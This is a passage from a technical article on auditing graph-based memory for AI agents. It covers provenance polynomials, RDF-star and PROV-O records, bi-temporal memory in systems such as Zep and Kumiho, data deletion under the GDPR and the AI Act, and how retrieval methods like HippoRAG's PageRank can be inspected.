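The query does not have to be run again after a deletion. According to 2007 slides by Green and colleagues, handling deletions was among the original purposes of the method, along with applying rules about which sources to trust. They wanted both for a system where many parties exchange data.

Replacing every triple in the polynomial with 1 gives 1 × (1 + 1) = 2, the number of derivations. Green and colleagues noticed that several kinds of annotated table, including tables with optional rows, repeated rows and uncertain rows, all needed the same two operations: multiplying annotations when joining rows and adding them when merging duplicate results. They proved that the usual laws for rearranging queries hold on such tables exactly when the annotations form a commutative semiring, a system with addition and multiplication that follow most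 of the familiar rules but need not allow subtraction or division. Polynomials are the most general case, so a database can compute the polynomial once and the user can substitute truth values or counts afterwards.

Their main example shows why a list of contributing rows is not enough. Two results of one query both depend on rows *r* and *s*, so their lists are identical. Their polynomials are different, with 2*s*² + *rs* for the first result and 2*r*² + *rs* for the second. If *r* turns out to be unreliable, setting it to 0 leaves 2*s*² for the first result and 0 for the second, which means the second has no remaining support.

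For the four notes, the two witnesses would show the effect of a deletion just as well as the polynomial. The polynomial also shows how often a derivation uses each triple. *PUG* (2018), which describes a framework for explaining query results, gives *p*³ + 2*pqr* as the provenance of a three-step path from a node back to itself. One route takes the same edge *p* three times, and two routes take *p*, *q* and *r* once each. Most auditors won't need that much detail, but it matters when someone uses the numbers to calculate confidence.

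### Shared triples and confidence

Extractors often attach a confidence score to each triple. The right way to combine these scores into one for the answer depends on the shape of the polynomial, because derivations that share a triple are not independent. *SPARQLcirc* (Wu, Hernández and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a graph of drug interactions, in which two derivations lead from aspirin to omeprazole, with probabilities of 0.680 and 0.471. Treating them as independent gives the answer a probability of 0.831, but the correct figure is 0.774 because both derivations end with the same triple.

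In the notes, the mistake gives the answer an impossibly high probability. Suppose t1, t2 and t3 each have a 0.9 chance of being sound. Each derivation then has a probability of 0.81, and treating the two as independent gives 1 − 0.19² ≈ 0.96. But both derivations depend on t1, so the answer can't be more probable than t1. Factoring out t1 gives 0.9 × (1 − 0.1²) ≈ 0.89.

Even 0.89 is too high if the writer of N3 copied N2, because N3 then adds no evidence and the figure should be 0.81. Query provenance traces an answer back only as far as the stored triples, so it can't show whether one source copied another.

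### The derivation belongs to the query

Where-, why- and how-provenance all depend on the wording of the query. Cheney and colleagues give pairs of queries that always return the same results but with different provenance.

Suppose the query for Ruiz's city also required the company to employ somebody. The answer would stay the same, since Ruiz herself satisfies the condition. But if the graph also contained t4, a triple about a colleague at Orrin Labs, the polynomial would become t1 × (t1 + t4) × (t2 + t3), and the colleague would appear in the explanation of where Ruiz works.

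Redundant conditions are a practical problem when a language model writes the queries, since it may phrase them differently from one day to the next. As a remedy, Cheney and colleagues describe keeping only the minimal witnesses, those from which nothing can be removed without losing the result. These are the same for all equivalent queries. In the example, they are still {t1, t2} and {t1, t3}, and they no longer include the colleague.

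### Two notes, one triple

An ordinary graph, like the one described at the start, stores (Orrin Labs, based in, Lyon) only once for both notes. If we call this triple m, the provenance of "Lyon" is t1 × m. If the author then withdraws N2, the system can either delete m and lose a fact that N3 still supports, or keep m with no record of whether any support remains.

A list of sources attached to m would solve this problem, but it stops working when the system needs to record anything else about each source. If m carries the sources N2 and N3, two extraction models and two confidence scores, no one can tell which model read which note or which score belongs to which reading. The solution is to store each extraction as a separate statement occurrence with its own identifier, and to attach the source, model and score to that occurrence.

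El Amrani and Galárraga keep occurrences separate in this way. Wu and colleagues instead give each triple exactly one identifier, because their method needs one probability per triple. In their model, somebody would have to decide how N2 and N3 together affect that probability before the calculation starts, and the answer's provenance would not show that decision.

### Attaching a record to a triple

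The usual standard for storing knowledge graphs is RDF, the Resource Description Framework of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). An RDF triple has places for a subject, a relation and an object, but none for a source. To record anything about a triple, including its source, a system first needs an identifier for that triple.

Wu and colleagues list four ways to identify a statement in a knowledge graph so that a source can be attached to it. The oldest, called reification, adds a node for the statement and describes its subject, relation and object in further triples. Wikidata has its own version, which gives every statement a node. The other two are named graphs and RDF-star.

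A named graph is a group of triples with a label. W3C's *RDF 1.2 Primer* (2026) shows how to add triples about the label, such as the publisher and licence of everything in the group. Named graphs work well when many triples come from one passage, which is common. Developers often use the label to mean "the source of these triples", but according to W3C, RDF has no standard way to express this, so an outside auditor has to learn the convention from somewhere else.

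RDF-star lets one triple appear inside another. It began as a proposal by the researcher Olaf Hartig, and a W3C working group took it up in 2022. The result, in a revised form, is part of W3C's *RDF 1.2 Concepts and Abstract Data Model* (2026), which had reached the stage of a candidate recommendation in April. In this version, a node called a reifier connects to a quoted triple through the relation "reifies", and further triples describe the reifier. For the two notes about Lyon, the graph would contain:

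- (o2, reifies, (Orrin Labs, based in, Lyon)) and (o2, source, N2)
- (o3, reifies, (Orrin Labs, based in, Lyon)) and (o3, source, N3)

The W3C standard explicitly allows one triple to have several reifiers, so the same statement from different sources can be recorded as separate occurrences. Queries can also use these records, as in a W3C tutorial example that finds everyone with the job title "Designer" and the authority for each claim.

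A graph can quote a triple without asserting it. In an example from W3C, the graph records Bob's claim that Alice's family name is Liddell without asserting that the claim is true. Quoted triples can therefore keep some of the qualifications that a bare triple loses. An extractor would have to recognize the "may" in "D. Ruiz may have moved to Velt", but it could then store a quoted triple marked as uncertain, and an ordinary query for Velt's employees would not return it.

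RDF provides a place for the record but doesn't specify its vocabulary. W3C's *PROV-O* (2013) is a widely used vocabulary built around entities, activities and agents. It defines an activity as something that happens over a period of time and acts on or with entities. In a graph memory, N2 would be an entity, the extraction run would be an activity that used N2, and o2 would be another entity that the run generated. The model would be the agent. Developers can also attach a plan to the link between an activity and an agent, and the prompt would fit naturally there. If the model acts on behalf of a company, the company can be recorded as a second agent that keeps some of the responsibility.

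None of this happens automatically. A developer who never saves the prompt will have a valid PROV record with no prompt in it.

### Following an answer back to the words

GraphRAGProv, the system that El Amrani and Galárraga presented in October 2026, combines most of these parts. An answer goes through the following steps.

1. A language model turns each passage into triples and supplies quotations for the subject, the relation and the object.
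2. A program looks up the quotations in the passage and records the positions of their first and last characters.
3. The system stores each extraction as a separate occurrence in RDF-star form, linked to its passage and to those positions.
4. A language model translates the user's question into SPARQL.
5. A tool called NPCS rewrites the query so that the database returns a polynomial with every answer.
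6. The user selects an identifier in the polynomial and sees the triple and the highlighted words behind it.

In El Amrani and Galárraga's example, a question about *Kafr Kasem* returns "Lebanese" with the polynomial id1 × id2. Selecting the identifier for the director's nationality leads to the sentence about a Lebanese film director mentioned earlier. The user can also edit the question or the query and see how the answer and its derivation change.

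The system doesn't fall back on text search if the query returns nothing, so the doubt about the KGCaRe example doesn't apply here. The polynomial comes from the same computation as the answer, so it accurately records which triples the database used.

According to Wu and colleagues, NPCS can't handle queries that follow a relation through any number of steps, such as finding everything that is directly or indirectly part of a company. Their own system, SPARQLcirc, handles these queries. It also stores the shared parts of derivations once, whereas NPCS returns a separate formula for each answer.

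El Amrani and Galárraga tested GraphRAGProv on 400 questions, half from 2WikiMultiHopQA and half from MuSiQue, and counted how many reached each stage.

| Stage | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| Query executed | 200 | 198 | 398 |
| Answer returned | 193 | 134 | 327 |
| Polynomial decoded | 193 | 118 | 311 |
| Complete trace to the text | 193 | 118 | 311 |

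In all 311 cases with a decoded polynomial, every identifier led to its occurrence and to matching words in the passage, and the answers matched those of an ordinary run of the query. Sixteen MuSiQue questions got an answer without a decoded polynomial. Most of the losses came earlier, when 71 queries ran but returned no results.

These numbers don't show how the system would perform on unseen questions, because the model had the expected answers when it built the graphs, and had them again, along with the reasoning behind them, when it wrote the queries. It also worked only from the passages that the test sets mark as relevant, so the system never had to find them. El Amrani and Galárraga acknowledge this and describe the setting as a way to examine the graphs and computations. The table also counts all answers returned, whether or not they are correct. Even with this help, the system returned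 no answer for a third of the MuSiQue questions, and a system without it would probably do worse.

### Complete traces with errors in them

The four cases that El Amrani and Galárraga inspected by hand are the more useful part of the evaluation. Three show problems that can exist in a complete trace or that no trace can reveal.

The misreading of "Indian" mentioned earlier occurred on a question about which country the director of the film *Meesaya Murukku* is from. The system's answer, India, is correct, and its trace passes every mechanical check because the word is in the passage at the recorded position. A person has to read the sentence around the highlighted word to find the misreading, since neither these checks nor a comparison with the answer key would reveal it.

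The system was asked when the publisher of the game *Labyrinth* ceased operating. It correctly answered 1986, using two triples that the text supports, but the query never established that the company, Acornsoft, had published the game. The polynomial accurately records the computation, but that computation answered a slightly different question. The model had access to the expected answer when it wrote the query, which may be how it chose the right company without looking up the connection.

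The question of when Aldobrandino's father was born returned nothing because, as described earlier, the father had two identifiers. In the algebra of Green and colleagues, anything absent from a result is annotated 0, whether the source text lacked the fact, the extractor missed it, the query was wrong or a node was split. El Amrani and Galárraga found the cause by inspecting the graph and the query themselves.

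Database researchers have studied why-not provenance, which explains why an answer is missing. *First-Order Provenance Games* (2013) treats query evaluation as a game and uses it to explain why there is no three-step path between two nodes. For queries without negation, the same game also yields the polynomials of answers that are present. *PUG* also covers both kinds of explanation. In the notes, an explanation for the absence of "Turin" could include the missing triple (Dana Ruiz, works at, Velt). The auditor would still have to notice that a node called "D. Ruiz" is recorded as working at Velt.

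The fourth case went better. The question was about the source of the river that the Caledon River flows into. MuSiQue designates two passages as necessary, but the trace showed that one passage supported both relations. Comparing answers would not have revealed this discrepancy in the test set.

The four cases are illustrations. El Amrani and Galárraga do not report how many of the 311 complete traces contain a misread sentence or a query that omits part of the question. Readers would learn much more about the system from that number than from the number of complete traces.

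### Queries that people write in advance

*Labyrinth* went wrong because a language model wrote a new query for the question. Alternatively, people can write a few queries, check them carefully and reuse them. Nasir, Saeed and colleagues (2026) did this in *OntoKG-EQ* for stock data from the Pakistani, Malaysian and Indonesian exchanges. Before designing the graph, they chose five types of question, such as which companies beat both their sector and the market over the same period. Each type has a SPARQL template that runs unchanged on all three markets.

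For every finding, the system collects the figures, the period and the sources as evidence, and it copies the values into the explanation without using a language model. The same graph and query should therefore always give the same explanation. The system's templates cover five types of question, and somebody has to write and test a new template before users can ask another type.

Nasir and colleagues caution that this repeatability doesn't guarantee a complete and correct explanation. The query must also be right, the system must select all the evidence that decided the result, and the display must copy and label the values correctly. Automatic checks of the graph's structure don't verify these conditions, since a wrong number in the right format passes the checks.

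Their first version failed the second condition. One rule flags a company announcement if the share price moved by at least 2% around that date or if trading volume was at least 1.5 times its usual level. The rule could flag an announcement because of trading volume but attach only the price movement as evidence. A reader would have seen a true finding with a real, traceable figure that didn't justify it.

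Nasir and colleagues look for such gaps by testing the condition separately on the whole graph, the finding's declared evidence and the evidence delivered to the reader. In the original release, the delivered evidence was sufficient for 19 of 21 findings. The other two lacked the volume figure, and all 21 passed after the repair. A polynomial should be less prone to such omissions because the database derives it from the query, so nobody has to list the evidence by hand.

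### A traced statement and a true one

The graph in OntoKG-EQ links its stored values for the KSE-100, the main index of the Pakistan Stock Exchange, to cells in a workbook. The workbook gives 157,496.1 for both 12 and 13 March 2026, but the regulator's original reports give 154,421.43 and 153,866.17. Both stored values are therefore more than 3,000 points too high. A reader who follows the trace will reach the right cell and find the same number as in the graph, so the trace alone does not reveal the error.

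Nasir and colleagues looked for such problems in 52 sampled cases, which depended on 2,357 workbook cells. Of these cells, 2,271 had a recorded origin but no independent review, and none of the 52 cases had all its inputs reviewed. The findings may still be correct, but for most of the data, the trace leads to a cell that no one has compared with anything else.

A system can calculate a correct result from incorrect figures. Eight monetary figures for two Pakistani companies matched the published accounts only after Nasir and colleagues corrected the figures' scale by a factor of one million. The scale error did not affect the growth rates the system calculated from them, because the factor cancels out when one year's figure is divided by another's.

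The strongest check in the same work used hospital waiting times in England. Nasir and colleagues recalculated from the raw data how many providers had at least 92% of waiting patients within 18 weeks in August 2026. The counts agreed exactly with the publisher's workbook for all 532 providers, and 91 met the target. This agreement makes a copying or arithmetic error unlikely. But Nasir and colleagues point out that the raw data and the workbook come from the same reports by the providers, so any provider's miscount would appear in both.

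An answer traced to accurate sources may still be out of date. The three notes in the trace behind "Lyon" may all have been true when somebody wrote them, but if D. Ruiz is Dana, the answer is out of date, and the expression t1 × (t2 + t3) contains no dates.

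## Can the memory show what it held at an earlier date?

To judge the answer "Lyon", an auditor needs to know what the memory contained on the day the system gave it. On 10 September nobody had written N4 yet, so the system could not have got "Turin" from the notes. By October N4 had arrived, and the system had what it needed to find the move to Turin. A trace through today's graph can't distinguish these two cases.

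### Two clocks

Databases handle this problem by storing two kinds of date. Valid time is when a fact was true in the world, and transaction time is when the database held it. A record with both is bi-temporal. *A Graph-Native Bitemporal Memory Store for Conversational AI Agents* (Niksarli and Baheti, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent in January that they take no medication and mentions a new prescription in March. A memory that overwrites the first statement keeps what is true now but loses what was true in January.

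In their system, each version of a memory has two intervals. Each interval includes its start and excludes its end, and a missing end means that it is still open. To find what the database held on date *d* about the state of the world on date *w*, a query looks for versions that satisfy both conditions:

valid_from ≤ *w* < valid_to  and  tx_from ≤ *d* < tx_to

Suppose a system recorded each of the four notes on the day somebody wrote it, and correctly took D. Ruiz to be Dana Ruiz. After N4, a full bi-temporal record of her jobs would look like this:

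| Statement | True in the world | Held by the system |
|---|---|---|
| Dana Ruiz works at Orrin Labs | From 3 March, no end known | 3 March to 20 September |
| Dana Ruiz works at Orrin Labs | 3 March to 1 September | From 20 September |
| Dana Ruiz works at Velt | From 1 September | From 20 September |

With both dates set to 10 September, the query returns only the first row, which leads to Lyon. That answer was already false, but it was the only one the memory held. If *w* stays at 10 September and *d* changes to today, the query returns the third row, which leads to Turin. The table also shows how long the memory was wrong about Ruiz's job (19 days) and when it received the correction.

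With the two clocks, the system can also distinguish a change from a mistake. If N4 had reported that Dana Ruiz never joined Orrin Labs, the system would close the first row on 20 September and add no second row, because the statement would not have been true for any period.

Niksarli and Baheti's own system produces only part of this table. As they describe it, an update closes the old version's transaction interval and adds one new version, which preserves what the memory held on 10 September. But the second row is missing, so a query today about where Ruiz worked in June would find nothing if it used both conditions. The agent's search tool filters only on valid time. For 10 September it would match both employers, because the old version's valid interval is still open.

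Finding an old version can be harder than storing it. Niksarli and Baheti's dated search found the answers to three of eight questions about dates, while their ordinary search found five. They attribute this to outdated versions crowding out the right one, because the dated search fetches 100 candidates before it checks any dates. That may not fully explain the result, since the test as described loads every message as a new memory, which would leave few outdated versions. Eight questions are also too few to establish much of a difference.

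### How Zep updates its graph

Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues (2025), in *Zep*, describe a commercial memory service for agents and its open-source graph engine, Graphiti. Graphiti puts four timestamps on each edge. Two give the period in which the fact was true, and two record when the system created the edge and when it invalidated it. N4 would pass through these steps:

1. The system stores N4 unchanged as an "episode", with 20 September as its reference date.
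2. A language model reads N4 together with the four messages before it and lists the entities in N4.
3. A search finds existing nodes with similar names or summaries. A language model decides whether "D. Ruiz" is one of them and, if so, writes an updated name and summary for the node.
4. A language model extracts the fact that Dana Ruiz works at Velt. It also decides whether this repeats a fact already stored between the same two entities.
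5. A language model works out the dates. Here it should set the start to 1 September.
6. A language model compares the new fact with related ones and should flag the job at Orrin Labs as a contradiction.
7. The system sets the end date of the Orrin Labs edge to 1 September, the start date of the new edge. It records the invalidation and leaves the old edge in the graph.

Steps 2 to 6 depend on a language model's judgement. Graphiti writes to the database with fixed queries, which keeps the format consistent, but a correctly formatted record can still contain a wrong decision.

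| Wrong decision | Effect on the memory |
|---|---|
| "D. Ruiz" gets a separate node | The job at Orrin Labs probably stays open |
| David Ruiz's move goes to Dana's node | Dana's job ends because David changed employer |
| The model dates the move to 20 September | Dana appears to stay at Orrin Labs for 19 extra days |
| The model misses the contradiction | Dana has two current jobs, one leading to Lyon and one to Turin |
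| The model sees a contradiction where Dana kept a part-time post | A true fact gets an end date |

Some start dates in the graph will mislead even when the model follows its instructions, because they may only show when somebody first mentioned the fact. Following the prompt, the model uses the message's date as the start date for a fact stated in the present tense. It would therefore record from N2 that Orrin Labs has been in Lyon since 10 March, although the company may have been there for decades.

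Graphiti also gives priority to new information when facts conflict. If someone wrongly wrote on 1 October that Dana Ruiz was back at Orrin Labs, the system could close the true edge to Velt. Old documents that arrive late pose a related problem. Suppose that in October an operator imports a June email placing Ruiz at Orrin Labs. If the model flagged a conflict with the Velt edge, the published rule, applied literally, would end her job at Velt in June, before it started. The software may guard against this, but Rasmussen and colleagues don't describe such a check.

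Because the old edge stays in the graph, an auditor can find such mistakes and reverse them. In *Graphiti*, Zep founder Chalef makes the stronger claim that users can "reconstruct states of knowledge at precise moments". This is possible for edges, but it takes some care. Graphiti writes the end date onto the existing edge, so the Orrin Labs edge is now valid only until 1 September. A query with both dates set to 10 September would skip it and return no employer, although the system treated that job as current on that day. The auditor has to notice that the edge was invalidated only on 20 September and ignore the end date for any earlier moment.

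Node summaries are harder to reconstruct than edges because the system rewrites them as new mentions arrive, and the four timestamps apply only to edges. Zep gives the answering model these summaries without dates. It also lists facts with their valid periods, but not the dates on which the system recorded them. An auditor could therefore recover every edge from 10 September without knowing which summary of Dana Ruiz the model received that day. The auditor could regenerate the summary from the stored episodes, but a language model might word it differently.

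Rasmussen and colleagues tested how well models answered questions with Zep. On questions about facts that had changed, Zep helped one model and slightly hurt another. The researchers did not count missed or false contradictions, so the published results don't show how often Graphiti closes the wrong edge.

### Rules for changing beliefs

The best-known framework in philosophy and logic for revising a set of beliefs is AGM, named after Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, who published it in 1985. It consists of postulates, conditions that any rational change of belief should meet. *Graph-Native Cognitive Memory for AI Agents* (Park, 2026) applies AGM to a graph memory called Kumiho.

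In Kumiho, each memory item has a series of revisions that nobody can edit, and a movable tag marks the current one. When a user's favourite colour changed from blue to black, the system added a revision, linked it to the old one with a "supersedes" edge and moved the tag. Its current beliefs are the contents of all tagged revisions. Kumiho also records every time a tag moves, so an auditor can look up which revision was current on any date. This history covers transaction time, which is when the system held a belief. Park's formal model of Kumiho has no interval for when the belief was true in the world, so that date would have to appear in the revision's content.

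| Postulate | In plain words | Park's position |
|---|---|---|
| Success | The new belief is among the current beliefs afterwards | Claims a proof |
| Inclusion | The change adds nothing except the new belief | Claims a proof |
| Vacuity | If the new belief conflicts with nothing, no old belief is lost | Claims a proof |
| Consistency | A new belief that is consistent in itself leaves a consistent set | Claims a proof |
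| Extensionality | Logically equivalent inputs have the same effect | Claims a proof |
| Relevance and Core-Retainment | Giving up a belief removes only what helped to support it | Claims a proof |
| Superexpansion and Subexpansion | Revising by two beliefs together fits with revising by one and then adding the other | Leaves open |
| Recovery | Giving up a belief and adding it back restores everything lost with it | Rejects |

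Relevance and Core-Retainment come from Sven Ove Hansson's work on belief bases, which are finite lists of stored beliefs without all their logical consequences. Park rejects Recovery because a revision can hold several beliefs. If the system drops one, it removes the tag from the whole revision, and adding that belief back does not restore the others. An operator who wants the earlier state can move the tag back, and the tag history will record the move. Rejecting Recovery is sensible for an audit because a deliberate rollback is easier to follow than an automatic one.

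The proofs are less secure than the table suggests. In Park's logic, every stored value is an independent statement, so "the favourite colour is blue" and "the favourite colour is black" do not contradict each other. Park relies on this independence to prove Consistency. But if the two statements don't conflict, Vacuity requires the memory to keep "blue" when "black" is added, and the update drops it. Park nevertheless treats the two statements as contradictory when discussing the colour example.

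The Relevance postulate also presents a problem. Suppose one revision holds both Dana Ruiz's employer and her nut allergy. When the system removes the belief about her employer, the allergy also disappears from its current beliefs, although the allergy did not support the claim about her job. Park concedes that adding such a belief back would not logically restore the one removed, but counts being stored in the same revision as a sufficient connection. However, Park's own statement of the postulate requires a logical connection. Storing one fact per item, which Park offers as an option, would avoid the problem.

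Park also ran 49 automated tests of the postulates, including ten revisions of one item in quick succession, and Kumiho passed them all. These are the developer's own tests, and they check the stored graph, not what a search returns. In Park's live system, a search for "favorite color" returned both revisions and ranked the outdated "blue" above "black", with scores of 4.70 and 3.27. The agent is prompted to prefer the newer memory when two conflict, so the language model still has to resolve a conflict that is already resolved in the formal model.

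The Success postulate requires the memory to accept whatever it is told to accept, and none of the postulates concerns truth, so Kumiho could satisfy them all while storing a false report that Ruiz had joined Velt. The agent also decides which item to revise. If it saved the new job as a separate item, both employers would remain current, and the revision rules would not detect the error. A language model writes Kumiho's summaries and invents possible future scenarios, which the system stores with the summaries to improve search, although Park claims that the graph "contains no fabricated information".

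### Removing a source

If the writer of N4 withdraws it, the note is easy to delete, but the system may already have used it in many other places.

| What N4 has affected | What a complete deletion requires |
|---|---|
| (Dana Ruiz, works at, Velt) | Delete it unless another source supports it |
| The node that joins "D. Ruiz" to "Dana Ruiz" | Remove the name and reconsider the merge |
| Summaries of that node and of its community | Write them again from the remaining sources |
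| Embeddings, the vectors used for search | Delete them and compute new ones for any rewritten text |
| An inferred fact, such as (Dana Ruiz, works in, Turin) | Delete it if it no longer has enough support |
| The end date on the job at Orrin Labs | Decide whether to remove it |

There is no good way to handle the end date. In Zep it would come directly from the Velt edge, so keeping it preserves part of what N4 reported. But if the system removes it, the old job becomes current and the memory returns "Lyon" again. An operator could mark the job as unconfirmed without giving a date, which reveals less than the end date but still suggests that something changed.

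To carry out such a deletion, the system needs a derivation record that lists the inputs to each fact, summary and vector it stores. It can then start at N4 and follow the links forward. For facts, provenance polynomials show which ones still have support without the withdrawn source. Summaries have no such formula, so the system has to discard each affected summary and generate a new one.

Existing systems keep parts of this record. Zep indexes the links between episodes and edges in both directions, so it can list the facts that came from N4. Kumiho can follow recorded dependencies from a changed belief. In Park's example, a user switches from warm to cool colours, and Kumiho finds an earlier choice of earth-tone palette that depended on the old preference. The agent then decides whether to change the palette. If nobody recorded the dependency when the agent chose the palette, Kumiho will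 miss it.

*Personal Agents and Conversational Memory* (An and Gentile, 2026) describes a memory that makes personal facts traceable to the conversations they came from. The system extracts RDF triples from each user message, keeps the original message and links every extracted entity to it. Like GraphRAGProv, it answers questions by running a SPARQL query that a model writes.

However, the links are too coarse for a precise deletion. An and Gentile attach provenance to entities and not to triples, so the node for Dana Ruiz would link to both N1 and N4 with no record of which note supplied which employer. They chose this because provenance for each triple would go beyond the tools for RDF 1.1 and make extraction harder for the model. They also want agents to update selected facts as a user's life changes, but the pipeline in their method section only merges new triples into the graph and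 has no step for retiring old ones.

Deleting Dana Ruiz's data at her request would involve more than withdrawing one note. Facts about her may come from other people's messages, and some may be stored on a separate "D. Ruiz" node that a search for her full name would miss. But N2 and N3 could stay, because they are about her former employer's address.

### Keeping history and erasing personal data

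The features that let an auditor reconstruct what the memory held on 10 September can also prevent data from being fully deleted. When an agent deletes a memory in Niksarli and Baheti's system, the software closes both intervals but keeps the content and its embedding. Kumiho hides a deprecated item from the agent's ordinary searches, but an operator can still retrieve it. If someone asked either system to forget a medical condition, the agent would stop mentioning it, but the database would still contain it. Deleting the text but keeping the embedding would not be enough either, since Park notes that researchers are still studying attacks that recover text from embeddings.

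Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the main European rule on deletion, entitles people to have their personal data erased "without undue delay" on certain grounds, such as when the organisation no longer needs the data, or when the person withdraws consent and the organisation has no other legal basis for keeping it. Exceptions include cases where the organisation needs the data to comply with a legal obligation or to defend a legal claim. The article doesn't mention graphs or embeddings. But under the GDPR, storage is a form of processing, so closing an interval or hiding a node is hard to describe as erasure while the data remain readable.

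The EU AI Act requires records to be kept, but only for high-risk systems. Under Article 12, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Under Articles 19 and 26, providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. A graph memory is not high-risk in itself, but a system that uses one to screen job applicants generally would be. Following an amendment that entered into force in July 2026, these duties apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

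These rules conflict less than they seem to. Article 12 requires a log of events, not a copy of every past state of the memory, and data protection law overrides the minimum period for keeping logs where the two differ. An operator can often log the date of a deletion, its legal ground and the number of facts removed without keeping the facts themselves. The entry should not include a hash of the deleted text (a short code computed from it), because anyone who guessed a sentence as short as N4 could confirm the guess by computing its hash.

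If the operator had erased N1 at Dana Ruiz's request, an audit of 10 September would be incomplete. The auditor could learn from the deletion entry that the memory once held something relevant to the answer "Lyon", but not what it was. Without that entry, the auditor could wrongly conclude that the system had answered with no stored fact about her.

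## Can an auditor see why these facts were retrieved?

Suppose the operator erased nothing, and an auditor can rebuild the graph as it stood in October, including the triples about Velt and Turin. The system still answered "Lyon". Its log shows that it fetched (Dana Ruiz, works at, Orrin Labs) and (Orrin Labs, based in, Lyon), so the auditor knows what the model received. The log doesn't record why the system fetched these two triples and left out the ones about Velt.

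Yang and colleagues present graph memory as a foundation for explainable agent behaviour, but their definition of reading from memory doesn't specify how facts are selected. The methods in use differ a lot in how much of the selection a person can check. LightRAG, HippoRAG and Microsoft GraphRAG each search their graphs differently. Two other methods were designed for existing graphs such as Freebase, a large public knowledge base. *Think-on-Graph* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023) has a language model choose which edges to follow. SubgraphRAG, introduced in *Simple Is Effective* (Li, Miao and Li, 2024), trains a small neural network to score triples.

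| System | What a person can check | What a person can't read |
|---|---|---|
| LightRAG | The keywords, the links to neighbours and the length limit | Why the model chose those keywords and why two vectors are similar |
| HippoRAG | The starting nodes, the links and the arithmetic | Why two names count as similar |
| Microsoft GraphRAG | The order of the summaries, the ratings and the length limit | Why the model gave a partial answer a high or low rating |
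| Think-on-Graph | The edges on offer and the edges chosen | Why the model preferred one edge to another |
| SubgraphRAG | How far each triple is from the entities in the question, and its score | How the network arrived at the score |

### Similar vectors and their neighbours

LightRAG first has a language model extract keywords from the question. According to *Addressing accuracy and hallucination of LLMs in Alzheimer's disease research* (2025), these are specific entities in "local" mode, broader concepts in "global" mode and both in "hybrid" mode. For the question about Dana Ruiz's city, the model might produce "Dana Ruiz" and "employment". *Revisiting RAG Retrievers* (2026) gives the remaining steps as formulas. The system finds entities and relations with vectors similar to the query's, adds their neighbours in the graph, then filters the results and cuts them to fit a token budget.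 Finally, it collects the source chunks for the entities and relations that remain.

The neighbour step is easy to check, because it retrieves facts that share a node with something the search has already found. The vector step is harder to check. Anyone with both vectors can recompute their similarity, but in the LightRAG setup that *ConRAG* (2026) uses for comparison, each vector has 1,536 numbers, and no single number has a meaning that a person can look up. An auditor could establish that "D. Ruiz" narrowly missed the cut-off, but not what about the name produced the score.

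The token budget can exclude a fact for reasons unrelated to its relevance. If the descriptions of Orrin Labs are long, they may fill the budget before the system reaches Velt. Graphiti, the engine behind Zep, also combines vector search with a search of neighbouring nodes, so an auditor would again be able to read some steps but not others.

### A PageRank score worked by hand

HippoRAG does more of its selection with arithmetic a person can follow. A language model extracts the named entities from the question, here just "Dana Ruiz", and the system matches each one to the node with the most similar name. Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues give a matching formula with no minimum similarity, so if a question were about somebody who isn't in the graph, retrieval would start from the node with the closest name.

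From these starting nodes, or seeds, the system runs an algorithm called Personalized PageRank. It imagines a walk that moves from node to random neighbouring node and regularly jumps back to the seed. With a single seed, as *Equivalence of Personalized PageRank and Successor Representations* (2025) explains, a node's score is the long-run probability of finding the walk there. If α is the probability of jumping back at each step, the scores satisfy

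*p* = α*s* + (1 − α)*Wp*

Here *p* lists the scores of all nodes, *s* is 1 for Dana Ruiz and 0 for every other node, and *W* divides each node's score equally among its neighbours. Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues set α to 0.5 after tuning on 100 training examples. For the path Dana Ruiz, Orrin Labs, Lyon, ignoring the direction of the arrows, this gives three equations:

- Dana Ruiz = 1/2 + 1/2 × (Orrin Labs ÷ 2)
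- Orrin Labs = 1/2 × (Dana Ruiz + Lyon)
- Lyon = 1/2 × (Orrin Labs ÷ 2)

The solution gives Dana Ruiz a score of 7/12, Orrin Labs 1/3 and Lyon 1/12. An auditor can also break a score down by route. The direct walk from Dana to Lyon contributes 1/16, three quarters of Lyon's score, and the rest comes from walks that go back and forth along the way.

If three more people join Orrin Labs, the company's node divides its score among five neighbours instead of two. Its own score stays at 1/3, but Lyon's falls to 1/30, although no fact on the path from Dana to Lyon has changed. The equations fully explain the drop, but the explanation involves three people unrelated to the question, and in a real graph it could involve thousands of nodes.

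HippoRAG ranks passages by adding up the scores of the names they contain. The table shows the results for the four notes, counting only people, companies and cities. The last column assumes that a similarity edge between "Dana Ruiz" and "D. Ruiz" works like any other edge.

| Passage | Original graph | Three more employees | Similarity edge added |
|---|---|---|---|
| N1 (Dana joins Orrin Labs) | 0.917 | 0.867 | 0.746 |
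| N2 and N3 (Orrin Labs in Lyon), each | 0.417 | 0.367 | 0.207 |
| N4 (D. Ruiz moves to Velt) | 0 | 0 | 0.212 |
| A note about each new employee | – | 0.367 | – |

Adding three more employees makes the notes about Lyon tie with notes about strangers. If the system keeps only two passages, the tie-breaking rule then determines whether the model receives the location of Orrin Labs. Adding the similarity edge raises N4 from zero to second place. Under HippoRAG's threshold of 0.8 for such edges, the note about Turin would reach the model at a similarity of 0.81 but not at 0.79.

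The walk also follows the links without using their labels, so all the scores would be the same if the graph contained (Dana Ruiz, turned down a job at, Orrin Labs) instead. A reader who sees "works at" on the path is likely to assume, wrongly, that the system went from Dana to her employer's city because of that relation.

*LiteRAG* (2026) penalises hubs, which are well-connected nodes such as a large employer, and adapts its threshold to each query. An auditor can check both rules, but needs the threshold used for the particular question, since the general settings don't determine it. *From RAG to Memory* (2025) introduces HippoRAG 2, which keeps PageRank but uses a language model more at question time, so the equations alone no longer determine which facts are retrieved.

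### Choices made by a language model

Microsoft GraphRAG starts its search by putting every community summary at an operator-chosen level of detail through the model. Edge and colleagues shuffle the summaries and divide them into batches. The model writes a partial answer from each batch and rates it from 0 to 100. The system then adds the partial answers to the final input, highest-rated first, until the input is full.

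The auditor can therefore see that a partial answer scored 30 and fell outside the limit. But the model wrote that score, and no formula connects it to the summaries. The shuffle may also put a summary in a batch with different ones on the next run, which could change the partial answer and its score.

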